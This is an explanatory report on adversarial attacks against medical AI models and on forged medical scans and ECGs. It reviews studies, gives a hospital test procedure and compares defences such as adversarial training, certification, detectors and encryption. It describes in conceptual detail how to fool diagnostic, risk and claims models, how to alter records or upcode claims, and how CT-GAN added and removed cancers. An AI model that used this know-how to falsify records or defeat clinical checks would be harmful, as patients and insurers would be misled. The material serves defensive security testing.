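The pneumothorax model was one of three ResNet-50 networks that Finlayson and colleagues attacked in 2018. The others detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs and melanoma in skin photographs. The PGD attacks used a perturbation limit of 0.02 and 20 steps. As a control, the researchers also pasted in patches from the ordinary medical images that the model had most confidently assigned to the target class.

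| Attack | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, by transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, by transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

On skin and chest images, patches transferred better than faint patterns did. In the control test on chest X-rays, the model's AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, a drop that accuracy alone would not have shown. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy probably held up because most of the test films showed no pneumothorax, and a model can be accurate on such a set by labeling nearly every film clear.

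ECGs needed a different attack because ordinary PGD left square steps in the tracing that no heart would produce, as Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They smoothed the perturbation by averaging each point with its neighbours, and used PGD to adjust the unsmoothed perturbation so that it would still fool the network after smoothing. They attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition to classify heart rhythms from single-lead ECGs and was 88% accurate on their test set.

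The attack changed the diagnosis on 74% of the tracings that the network had classified correctly, which would leave overall accuracy at about 23%. Two specialists judged that nearly all the altered tracings still showed the original rhythm. Han and colleagues then made 1,000 variants of one successful example by adding random noise and smoothing again. The network misclassified all 1,000, so keeping a list of known altered tracings would give a defender little protection.

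These attackers could edit the recording itself. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) instead built a device that injected a malicious signal into an ECG sensor. It changed the diagnosis in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts over two minutes. Digital results can therefore overstate what an attacker could do at the bedside, although 3 successes in two minutes might be enough for someone who needs only one abnormal beat on record.

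Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared a convolutional network, ResNet, with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates each to all the others. The researchers trained both to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. Without an attack, the two did equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 for ResNet and 0.958 for the transformer. PGD with a limit of 0.0015 cut these to 0.429 and 0.827.

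The Square attack was slower than PGD, taking about 32 seconds per image on ResNet instead of 2.5, and weaker, changing the predictions for 24% of image tiles instead of 50%.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that transformers were inherently robust and that pathology products should use them. The limits on the size of the changes make this hard to accept. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it would disappear if the attacker saved the file. (X-rays often have 4,096 grey levels or more, which makes 0.0015 about six levels.) When the researchers raised the limit to 0.1, PGD changed the predictions for 61% of tiles with the transformer and 64% with ResNet. They discounted this result because 0.1 was close to what a person could see, but they based that threshold on one doctor looking at three tiles, and an attacker could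 still use changes much larger than 0.0015 while staying below 0.1.

Changing pixels by one grey level can be enough to make a model misclassify a medical image. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which changes of at most 0.004, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI.

### Tests of newer and larger models

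More recent tests also count against inherent robustness. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) attacked a vision transformer that graded diabetic retinopathy. Over many small steps, they altered each photograph until its internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes before choosing a label, resembled that of a photograph with a different diagnosis. With changes limited to 0.02, accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%, and on a second set of retinal images from 87.2% to about 27%. The attack worked less well on a skin dataset, where a different transformer still classified 51.5% of images correctly at a limit of 0.1.

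Many newer medical products build on a foundation model, a large network that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for one fixed pattern that would disrupt any of seven such models. They trained the pattern on 900 images against one model, UNI2-h, to make its representation of each altered image as different as possible from its representation of the original. Training took 13 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

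On new images of nine tissue types, the pattern cut UNI2-h's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, about the same as guessing. It also worked on models not used to make it, cutting Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect on any of the seven models.

The limit was 20 grey levels out of 255, about 50 times the 0.0015 limit in the earlier pathology study. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but a reader study would be needed to test that. The effect was also milder on whole slides than on small tiles. A pattern trained to attack SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about entire slides, lowered its overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell more on some tasks. For oestrogen-receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, it fell from 79.3%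 to 60.6%.

Models that answer written questions about images have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used more than 88,000 questions covering eight types of medical image. As supplied, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 78.0% correctly on clean images and 59.5% on images altered by PGD. After ordinary training on the medical questions, it answered 95.4% correctly on clean images but 26.1% on altered ones. A hospital that compared the two versions only on clean images would therefore choose the one more vulnerable to attack.

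Buyers may also see robustness tests that involve no attacker. *MedFM-Robust (2026)* tested medical and general models on 40 kinds of image degradation, 28 of them specific to medicine. When answering questions about images, the medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. Such results are useful for a hospital with old scanners, but they are weak evidence of security, because the pathology models that withstood random noise failed badly against deliberately designed noise.

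### A test procedure

These steps use the hospital's pneumothorax model as the example.

1. **Decide what access to assume.** Begin with white-box access. If the supplier refuses to share the model, the contract can require the supplier to run this part. The hospital can still try transfer attacks from public chest X-ray networks, and query attacks through the normal interface.

2. **Choose several size limits.** For an 8-bit image, 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels make a reasonable start. The highest limit should be near the point at which radiologists begin to notice something wrong. For an ECG, the limit should be in millivolts, so that a cardiologist can judge it.

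3. **Include the real preprocessing.** Before an X-ray reaches the network, software may adjust its contrast, shrink it from thousands of pixels across to 224, and rescale its values. The attack should calculate gradients through all these steps. The tester should then save the altered film as a DICOM file and run it through the product as installed, because rounding or resizing may destroy the pattern. If an intruder could also reach the image after resizing, that needs its own test.

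4. **Strengthen the attack until accuracy stops falling.** Twenty steps may not be enough, so try 100 and then 1,000, from several random starting points. Count an image as broken if any attack breaks it.

5. **Run two controls.** Random noise at the same limit should do very little. An attack with no size limit should succeed nearly every time, and if it doesn't, the test is probably faulty.

6. **Adapt the attack to every defence.** If the product blurs images or screens them with a detector, the attack must take this into account from the start.

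7. **Report missed cases and false alarms separately, with denominators.** A doctor who wants the insurer to pay for a CT scan needs a false alarm, while an intruder trying to hurt a patient would rather cause a miss. Han and colleagues counted successes only among tracings that the network had first classified correctly, whereas Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues counted any tile whose prediction changed, so their rates are not directly comparable.

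Sample size also matters. If an attack fails on all 300 films in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The procedure misses some attacks, because attackers don't have to limit how much they change each pixel. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images (2026)* notes that research on attacking chest X-ray models is still fairly limited and mostly concerns attacks that keep within such a limit. Testers should also try cruder changes, like the cropping and blurring that attackers used against the web-page detector. Text written on an image can also redirect a model that reads words, and needs separate tests.

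### How a weak test gives false assurance

A model can pass a robustness test because it is robust or because the attack was weak. When Wang and colleagues used one-step FGSM on UNI2-h, accuracy fell only to 67.2%, but a stronger attack reduced it to chance level. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the model's weakness look moderate.

Defences make this mistake easier because they can hide the gradient without removing the vulnerability. Suppose a product rounds every X-ray to 16 grey levels before analysing it. Almost any tiny change to a pixel then has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester sees a success rate of 0%. But an attacker could calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then make changes large enough to survive it. Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2018 that researchers had quickly broken a series of promising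 defences that relied on hidden gradients.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models (2025)* shows how much the choice of attack can affect results. The model detects defects in manufactured goods. On one dataset, its AUROC was 97.7% on clean images, 78.2% under FGSM, 76.2% under PGD and 67.1% under an attack adapted to every part of the defence. On a second dataset, ordinary PGD did slightly more damage than the adapted attack, so there is good reason to run both.

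In pathology, Wang and colleagues blurred each slide image to remove the fine adversarial pattern, which restored most of the lost accuracy. They then trained a new pattern with the blur included in the calculation. Even on blurred images, it caused severe accuracy losses in UNI2-h and substantial ones in the other six models. The blur also removed detail that pathologists need.

AI agents can now do much of this work cheaply. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 security audits of clinical prediction models from written instructions, for less than a dollar per audit. But the instructions specified FGSM as the main gradient test, and the developers had trained some of the models on FGSM examples to harden them. Agents that follow such instructions perfectly will produce reassuring scores for models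 that PGD might break, so a hospital that delegates the test still has to choose the attacks.

### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is learning. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, which applied the method to chest X-rays, starts from two opposed calculations. One finds the change δ, within the size limit, that most increases the loss on each image. The other adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower the loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training combines them:

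minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the correct label. In practice, PGD finds an approximate worst case for each batch of images, and the model learns from those altered images with their correct labels.

The table shows the effect on clean and attacked images. It also includes robustness tokens, a defence that adds a few trained inputs to a transformer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The kidney and stomach cancer results are AUROCs under PGD with a limit of 0.0015, and the other results are accuracies.

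| Defence and model | Clean, before → after | Attacked, before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet, kidney cancer | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.429 → 0.932 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, transformer, kidney cancer | 0.958 → 0.938 | 0.827 → 0.906 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, ResNet, stomach cancer | 0.782 → 0.754 | 0.000 → 0.595 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues |
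| Adversarial training, Qwen3-VL-4B, image questions | 95.4% → 92.8% | 26.1% → 82.3% | Pramana and colleagues |
| Robustness tokens, UNI2-h, tissue types | 97.4% → 97.3% | 12.3% → 14.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Robustness tokens, Prov-GigaPath, tissue types | 96.4% → 97.2% | 48.7% → 10.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The tokens barely reduced clean accuracy but gave almost no protection, and with Prov-GigaPath they made the results much worse. Adversarial training protected the models far better, though it lowered clean accuracy by up to about three points.

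The break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues helps show whether adversarial training is worth a loss of three points. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the training loses 2.7 points on clean images and gains 56.2 on attacked ones. If all errors do equal harm, it reduces total harm only when more than about 4.5% of images are attacks. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Few hospitals would expect 0.5% of their images to be attacks, but an insurer checking claims from a dishonest clinic might.

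These gains may also be specific to the attack used in training. Pramana and colleagues trained and tested only with PGD. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, who also trained with PGD, tried AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. At its strongest setting, AdvDrop changed the ordinary ResNet's predictions for 56% of tiles and the adversarially trained ResNet's predictions for 76%.

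ECG models have a similar problem. *SCAR (2025)* describes an attack that visibly reshapes the heartbeat to resemble another condition. A model trained on PGD examples resisted this attack 90.2% of the time, but a model trained on the reshaped heartbeats resisted PGD only 3.0% of the time. A model trained on both also resisted the reshaping attack 90.2% of the time, and its accuracy on unaltered ECGs was 71.2%. A supplier who says a model has had adversarial training should therefore say which attacks were used in that training and which others the model has since been tested against.

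### Certification

Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer on a given image. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn it. Pramana and colleagues give the size of change that the method rules out as

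R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The method gives no certificate if p is 0.5 or less.

R measures the total size of a change, found by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For the X-ray in the linear example, moving every pixel by one grey level gives 224 × 1/255, or about 0.88. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, already a quarter of the range from black to white, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.993, and R is about 0.62. Because this is less than 0.88, even a unanimous result does not rule out that a one-level change to every pixel could alter the answer.

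More noise would give a larger R but make a pneumothorax harder for the model to detect. The loss in clean accuracy is the difference between the ordinary model's accuracy and that of the smoothed vote. Pramana and colleagues experimented only with PGD, so they did not measure this loss for medical images, and a buyer should ask the supplier to measure it. Each certificate also requires running the model hundreds or thousands of times, which Pramana and colleagues describe as computationally demanding for large models. *CPR (2025)* notes the same need for repeated sampling in ECG analysis.

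### Detecting altered inputs

A detector screens for altered images before they reach the clinical model, without changing the model itself. If staff simply review the images it flags, accuracy on clean images stays the same, but false alarms take up staff time. Wang and colleagues trained a small detector that caught 99.66% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. A larger version caught 99.78% and wrongly flagged 0.48%.

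Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 100 images in a million are attacks, the small detector catches nearly all of them but raises about 13,100 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. The larger detector raises about 4,800 false alarms. Combining results across a slide would help, because a pattern applied to the whole slide should set off alarms on most of its tiles. A more serious concern is that Wang and colleagues adapted their attack to beat the blur but not the detector. An attacker with a copy of the detector could include it in the gradient calculation and look for a pattern that fools both networks.

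Wang and colleagues suggest rescanning the glass slide when an alarm goes off. If the new scan passes, someone probably altered the file after the first scan. If it fails, the next step is to scan a slide known to be clean, which shows whether the fault lies in the scanner or on the patient's slide. A radiology department can't repeat an X-ray as freely, because each one exposes the patient to more radiation. It would do better to start by comparing the suspect file with the hash stored at capture.

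## Testing models that read health records, insurance claims and sensor data

The attacks on X-rays changed tens of thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. A risk model may use only ten or twenty facts about a patient, many of which cannot change by a small amount. A diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so the smallest change an attacker can make to a coded record is to add, remove or replace a whole code, as Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) explain in *SurvAttack*.

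Values in a record also depend on one another. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have neighbouring codes but almost never appear in the same patient, and a broken hip can't be both an open and a closed fracture. *TabularBench* (2024) adds that software often calculates further inputs from the ones it receives, so an attacker who alters a few values may not know what else will change.

Some fields in a record, such as race and sex, are effectively fixed, but attacks designed for images can change them anyway. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) tested four such attacks on tables of personal data. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across a model's decision boundary, altered people's race and sex. FGSM and PGD did not, though nothing in their design prevents it.

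A false value must also get past staff. A nurse who sees a potassium level of 9 in a patient who looks well will suspect a spoiled sample and repeat the test. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites research with a major bank in which manual checks like this could deflect attacks.

Few ready-made tests include medical limits, so a hospital will usually have to write its own. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found 61 attacks on models that use tabular data, mostly general-purpose or aimed at cybersecurity and finance. Thirteen of the 19 gradient-based attacks were adapted from attacks on image models.

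### Writing the limits as constraints

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, treat the attack as a search for a change δ to a record x that meets three conditions:

M(x + δ) ≠ y,  x + δ obeys T,  cost(δ) ≤ B

M is the model, y is the correct answer, T is a list of rules, and B is the most effort the attacker will put in. The effort a change takes depends on how many fields it alters and how far each value moves relative to that field's usual spread. A tester finds the smallest plausible change that alters the decision by lowering B until no change works.

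Some rules in T cover single fields, such as a permitted range or a list of valid codes, and others cover relations between fields. A hospital should add a rule, based on its threat model, that states which fields the attacker can write to.

Experts can write the rules that a record must satisfy to be possible, or software can find them in existing records. Ben-Tov and colleagues used software that tolerates a few exceptions, so that one mistyped record doesn't eliminate a good rule. They judge a set of rules by whether real records pass and impossible ones fail.

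Tests that use medical rules to limit attacks can make a model look safer than it is if real patients break those rules, because the tests will skip changes that an attacker could make. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) used 247 medical rules. One capped systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, and another required anyone with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to have smoked or had harmful exposure at work. Many real patients would break at least one of these two rules. Even under all 247 rules, white-box attacks on a model that predicts whether a patient will die within four years succeeded 33% to 65% of the time, depending on the method.

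Ben-Tov and colleagues contradicted some earlier research that had concluded such rules make models naturally hard to attack. With the type of rules used in that research, their attack succeeded up to 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% before.

### A risk score with numbers

Suppose the hospital's deterioration model uses this formula, with weights invented for the example:

z = −7 + 0.03 × age + 0.8 × lactate + 3 × (heart rate ÷ systolic pressure)

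The model converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a patient who scores 50% or more gets an intensive care bed. Lactate is a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen. The software calculates the ratio in the last term, called the shock index, from the two vital signs.

A 70-year-old patient has a lactate of 1.6, a heart rate of 96 and a systolic pressure of 120, so z = −7 + 2.1 + 1.28 + 2.4 = −1.22 and the score is 23%. The attacker is a nurse who enters vital signs but can't change the patient's age or laboratory results. The tester assumes that staff would question any vital sign more than 25 points from the last reading, and measures the size of an attack as the total number of points changed.

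| Change | New score | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Age from 70 to 111 | 50% | The nurse cannot edit age |
| Shock index from 0.80 to 1.21, vital signs unchanged | 50% | The index must equal 96 ÷ 120 |
| Lactate from 1.6 to 3.2 | 51% | The result comes from the laboratory |
| Systolic pressure from 120 to 79 | 51% | The pressure moves by 41 points |
| Systolic pressure from 120 to 95 and heart rate from 96 to 115 | 50% | None |

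The change in the last row uses 44 points, and no permitted change uses fewer. With two editable fields, a computer can try all 2,601 combinations. A record with hundreds of possible codes needs a guided search. *SurvAttack*, for example, scores each single change by its effect on the prediction, then applies the best ones while the record stays plausible.

The two false readings together look like a patient getting worse, so staff would probably believe them. If a second person repeated the measurements before anyone assigned the bed, and the software rejected entries that differed from the repeat measurements by more than 10 points, the nurse could raise the score only to 33%. A different attacker, such as an intruder who could write to the laboratory system, would need to change only the lactate value.

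### Experiments on patient records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a neural network that predicted deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. The network used 19 vital signs and laboratory values per hour, or 912 entries per patient. For more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive, changing about 27 entries (about 3%), each by no more than 15% of its range, made it predict death. Turning a predicted death into a predicted survival was harder.

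The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours, and the model was especially sensitive to sodium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians which measurements most need to be right, so they did not strictly require the changes to be plausible. They also filled gaps in the data with averages, so some of the 27 changes may have altered results for tests that nobody had done. A forger would find it hard to make such changes unnoticed.

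The attack in *SurvAttack* included plausibility rules. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used it on models that rank patients by how soon they are likely to develop acute kidney injury. They measured the share of patient pairs that a model ordered correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When they attacked the records of all 3,549 test patients, the share for one model, DeepSurv, fell from 69% to 6%, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. Random changes to the codes in the records lowered the share only to 56%.

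Someone who wants to move one patient up the list needs to edit only one record, though few attackers could edit 3,549. The edits might be noticed, however. The test used a neural network rather than a clinician to assess whether each altered record still resembled the original, and the attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, which the patient's own doctor would probably question.

### Claims models and favourable codes

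Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, attacked models that predicted heart failure, kidney disease and dementia from insurance claims. They could only query the models, and could replace at most five diagnosis codes per patient with others from the same category. Five codes were about 3% of an average patient's codes in the heart failure data. The attack succeeded for 12% to 15% of all test patients, depending on the disease, when averaged over three models, while random replacements succeeded for about 1%.

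In one case, replacing three diagnoses in a patient's record cut the heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. Alcohol abuse became alcohol dependence in remission, chronic airway obstruction became chronic bronchitis, and low back pain became a neck complaint. Such records can be false even if, as Ye and colleagues argue, they still look reasonable.

If an insurer pays a clinic more for patients with high predicted risk, the clinic gains by making these replacements in reverse. When a patient has both bronchitis and airway obstruction, and the coding rules allow either code, choosing the higher-paying one is usually legal. Coding an alcohol problem that ended years ago as current abuse misstates the patient's health, though a hurried coder could do it by mistake. Knowingly billing for back pain when the patient has neck pain is fraud.

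A tester should sort successful code replacements by whether the new code also accurately describes the patient. If both codes are accurate and their scores differ widely, the insurer should change the model or the payment rule, because honest clinics will learn to use the better-paid code. If the new code is false, the insurer needs to catch it like any other upcoding, by comparing the claim with the patient's notes and test results.

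Chang and colleagues describe an attack by Raja and colleagues that added typing errors to doctors' notes, which made software that assigns codes from the notes less accurate. Hurried notes are full of typing errors anyway, so an altered note can remain true and look ordinary even though the resulting insurance claim is false.

Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from transformers because fewer than 5% of attacks on their transformer succeeded for heart failure and dementia. For kidney disease, however, 12.9% of attacks on the transformer succeeded, compared with 8.8% on an older recurrent network, so an insurer should test its own model before relying on that advice.

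### A glucose system with connected devices

People with diabetes can wear a sensor that sends glucose readings to a phone app. A model predicts their glucose over the next 30 or 60 minutes, and the app recommends a dose of insulin or sends it to a pump. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) studied what would happen if someone altered the readings between the sensor and the app. The study used a public prediction model and stored data from six patients, so nobody was at risk.

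The simulated attacker could change only the sensor readings, and had to keep them between the threshold for high glucose and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the data. The attacker aimed to make the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low, an error that could lead to a fatal insulin overdose. Depending on the patient, the attack succeeded for 67% to 100% of normal readings with the fasting threshold of 125 mg/dL, and for 44% to 98% with the after-meal threshold of 180 mg/dL.

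These false readings were high, so even a perfectly accurate model might have made the same prediction. Hardening the model against tiny changes would do little against readings that misstate the patient's glucose. The designer has to protect the connection and check the readings independently.

Manufacturers often assess the security of only their own part of a system. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 US-cleared medical devices that use machine learning and judged that more than 80% of the manufacturers had published no security assessment or had used an inadequate method. The maker of one eye-screening product had assessed its software thoroughly but not the camera that supplied the images. The camera came with a computer running Windows 7. Buyers should ask for an assessment of the whole system, including devices from other companies.

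### AI agents as auditors

In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed audits of six models of this kind, which predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care. Each agent received a model, patient data and outlines of the algorithms, and had to write and run the code itself. The agents calculated a score out of 100, with 35% for resistance to FGSM, 25% for resistance to membership inference, 20% for how well predicted probabilities matched outcomes, and 20% for how much patients' data had to change to alter the prediction.

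A third agent, the older GPT-4o, succeeded in 11 of 18 runs. In six of its seven failures, it submitted nothing or an empty file, which a hospital would notice. In the seventh, it measured all four parts correctly but added them up wrong, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84. A hospital can avoid this error by having ordinary software calculate the total.

A model's total score can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly. An attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) cut one breast cancer model's AUROC from above 0.99 to about 0.5, roughly chance level. The model still scored 71 overall, enough for a "conditional" verdict, because it did well on other parts of the assessment. Hospitals should therefore set a minimum score for each part.

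The FGSM test was also difficult to apply to models built from decision trees, which have no usable gradient, so the agents calculated gradients on a simple substitute model. Two hardened tree models lost no accuracy under this attack, either because they were robust or because the substitute's gradients were ineffective against them. The study did not establish which. A search that queries the tree models directly would help to settle this.

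The instructions also had no rules for keeping the altered records plausible. The intensive care models used eight inputs, including age and sex, and the specified attack shifted all of them. A hospital could give the agents a list of the fields they can edit, the limits on those fields and the relations between them, and ask for the smallest change that meets these constraints.

### Comparing the defences

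| Defence | False vital signs | Altered glucose readings | False claim codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and consistency checks | Catch a pressure of 79 after 120, but miss 95 with a heart rate of 115 | Catch sudden jumps, but may miss a gradual rise | Catch impossible combinations, but miss plausible false codes |
| A second source for critical values | A repeat measurement by someone else | A finger-prick test | Test results and prescriptions that fit the diagnosis |
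| Hard limits on automated actions | A doctor confirms before anyone assigns a bed | A cap on insulin without confirmation | A cap on automatic payments |

Range and consistency checks take little enough computing to run on every record, and they also catch accidental errors. But an attacker who knows the rules can stay within them, as the constrained attacks do. Strict rules also flag genuine records. If a hospital used Liu's blood pressure limit as a live check, it would flag many people who just have high blood pressure.

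A second measurement gives more protection if it comes from a source the attacker can't alter. In the glucose study, the attacker could not alter finger-prick readings that patients entered by hand. A second reading from the same sensor would give much less protection, because an attacker who altered one reading could alter both. Second measurements take time, so a hospital should save them for values that could change an important decision.

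Hard limits on insulin doses reduce the harm from an attack even when nobody detects it. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120, which is also the target, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. A false reading of 240 would lead the app to recommend three units, which by this arithmetic would bring glucose to zero. If the pump can give only one unit without a finger-prick test, glucose falls to about 80, which is still safe. The limit must cover the total over several hours, or the pump could give one unit repeatedly. It must also be in the pump itself, where someone who takes over the app can't remove it. The drawback is that a patient whose glucose really is 240 has to do a finger-prick test before getting the full dose.

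## Checking whether scans and records have been falsified

Like the false glucose readings, a falsified scan can mislead doctors as well as models. Suppose someone adds a nodule to a CT scan of a patient's lungs before the radiologist opens it. The radiologist reports a probable cancer. A screening model flags the same nodule, which seems to confirm the report, but both findings rest on the same false image. The patient's own doctor usually reads only the report. A surgeon plans a biopsy from the images, an insurer approves it, and a radiologist compares the next year's scan with the false one. A developer may later train a model on the falsified scan.

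An attacker could also alter a few scans and demand a ransom to reveal which ones, as *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes. Until the hospital finds the altered scans, its staff have reason to distrust every scan in the archive.

### How CT-GAN fooled three radiologists

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether software could convincingly add or remove lung cancer in scans without manual editing. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both. They blanked out the middle of small cubes of scanned lung tissue and trained the first network to fill the gap to match its surroundings. One version was trained only on nodules at least 10 mm across, so it always filled the gap with a large nodule. The other was trained only on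 harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it replaced a cancer with healthy-looking tissue. The training scans came from a free public collection of 888, and each version took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 complete scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The software had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from 30. Another 10 showed real cancers and 10 showed healthy lungs. Afterwards the researchers explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind.

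| Altered scans | Misdiagnosed before the warning | Misdiagnosed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The figures after the warning come from only 15 readings each, so 60% is nine and 87% is thirteen. The 94% is also uncertain, because the study's patient-by-patient counts give 90%. Neither problem changes the overall result much. The radiologists had read the unaltered scans well, missing one real cancer in 30 readings and reporting none that wasn't there.

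The researchers also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. They report that it misdiagnosed every altered scan, but by their own counts the model still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which they had removed it. Either way, a hospital could not have relied on the model to correct the radiologists' errors.

The radiologists agreed that all the added cancers needed some follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy gives the hospital a chance to discover the mistake, but a patient whose cancer has been erased from the scan is sent home untreated. The warning also helped least with removals. The radiologists recognised 2 of the 30 places where the software had erased a nodule, and they wrongly suspected 5 of the 23 places that had not been altered.

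Cruder forgeries were easier to spot. When the researchers used software to paste real nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans, the radiologist with five years of experience identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because these three agreed closely with one another. Their agreement is weak support, since three people fairly early in their careers could share the same blind spots. Later studies have tested other readers. The first trial did, however, give the radiologists far more chances to notice something odd than they would have at work, because three-quarters of the scans were falsified. Only one of them remarked on anything, which was some noise in a single scan.

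The researchers also tested whether an intruder could alter scans in a working hospital. With permission, they intercepted and changed scans of a medical dummy on the hospital's internal network. The network carried the images in readable form, even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. The supplier of the PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

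### Synthetic heart tracings and newer image generators

CT-GAN changes a small part of a real scan, but other software can produce a whole recording. For *DeepFake electrocardiograms using generative adversarial networks are the beginning of the end* (2021), Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues trained a GAN on 7,233 normal ECGs and used it to make 150,000 new ones. A commercial program that hospitals use to interpret ECGs classified 81.3% of these as normal and rejected none as invalid.

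The researchers made the synthetic ECGs so that scientists could share data without exposing patients, but someone could file one in place of a real recording to hide a heart condition. The commercial program was designed to detect heart disease rather than forgeries, so a forensic test might do better. In the synthetic normal tracings, for example, the P wave (the small bump at the start of each beat) lasted 117 milliseconds on average, compared with 105 in the real ones. But the two ranges overlap so much that this difference would help more in detecting a large batch of forgeries than a single one. For a single tracing, comparing it with the patient's earlier ECGs would probably be more useful.

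Forgers can choose from a growing number of tools for faking medical images. Chang and colleagues describe Jekyll, which alters a patient's chest X-ray or retinal photograph to show a disease the attacker chooses. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) includes fakes from twelve generators, covering six types of medical image. *CTForensics* (2026) covers ten generators for CT alone.

Most people who generate synthetic medical images have honest reasons, such as training models or testing equipment, but their images can accidentally end up in a patient's record. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) gave the standard an optional field that marks a file as artificial, though it acknowledges that bad actors would ignore the field.

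### Encrypting transfers

The earliest place a hospital can block a forger on the network is between the scanner and the archive. TLS, the protocol that protects most websites, encrypts data in transit and lets the receiver detect any change made on the way. It can also check each machine's identity. DICOM has supported TLS for about 25 years.

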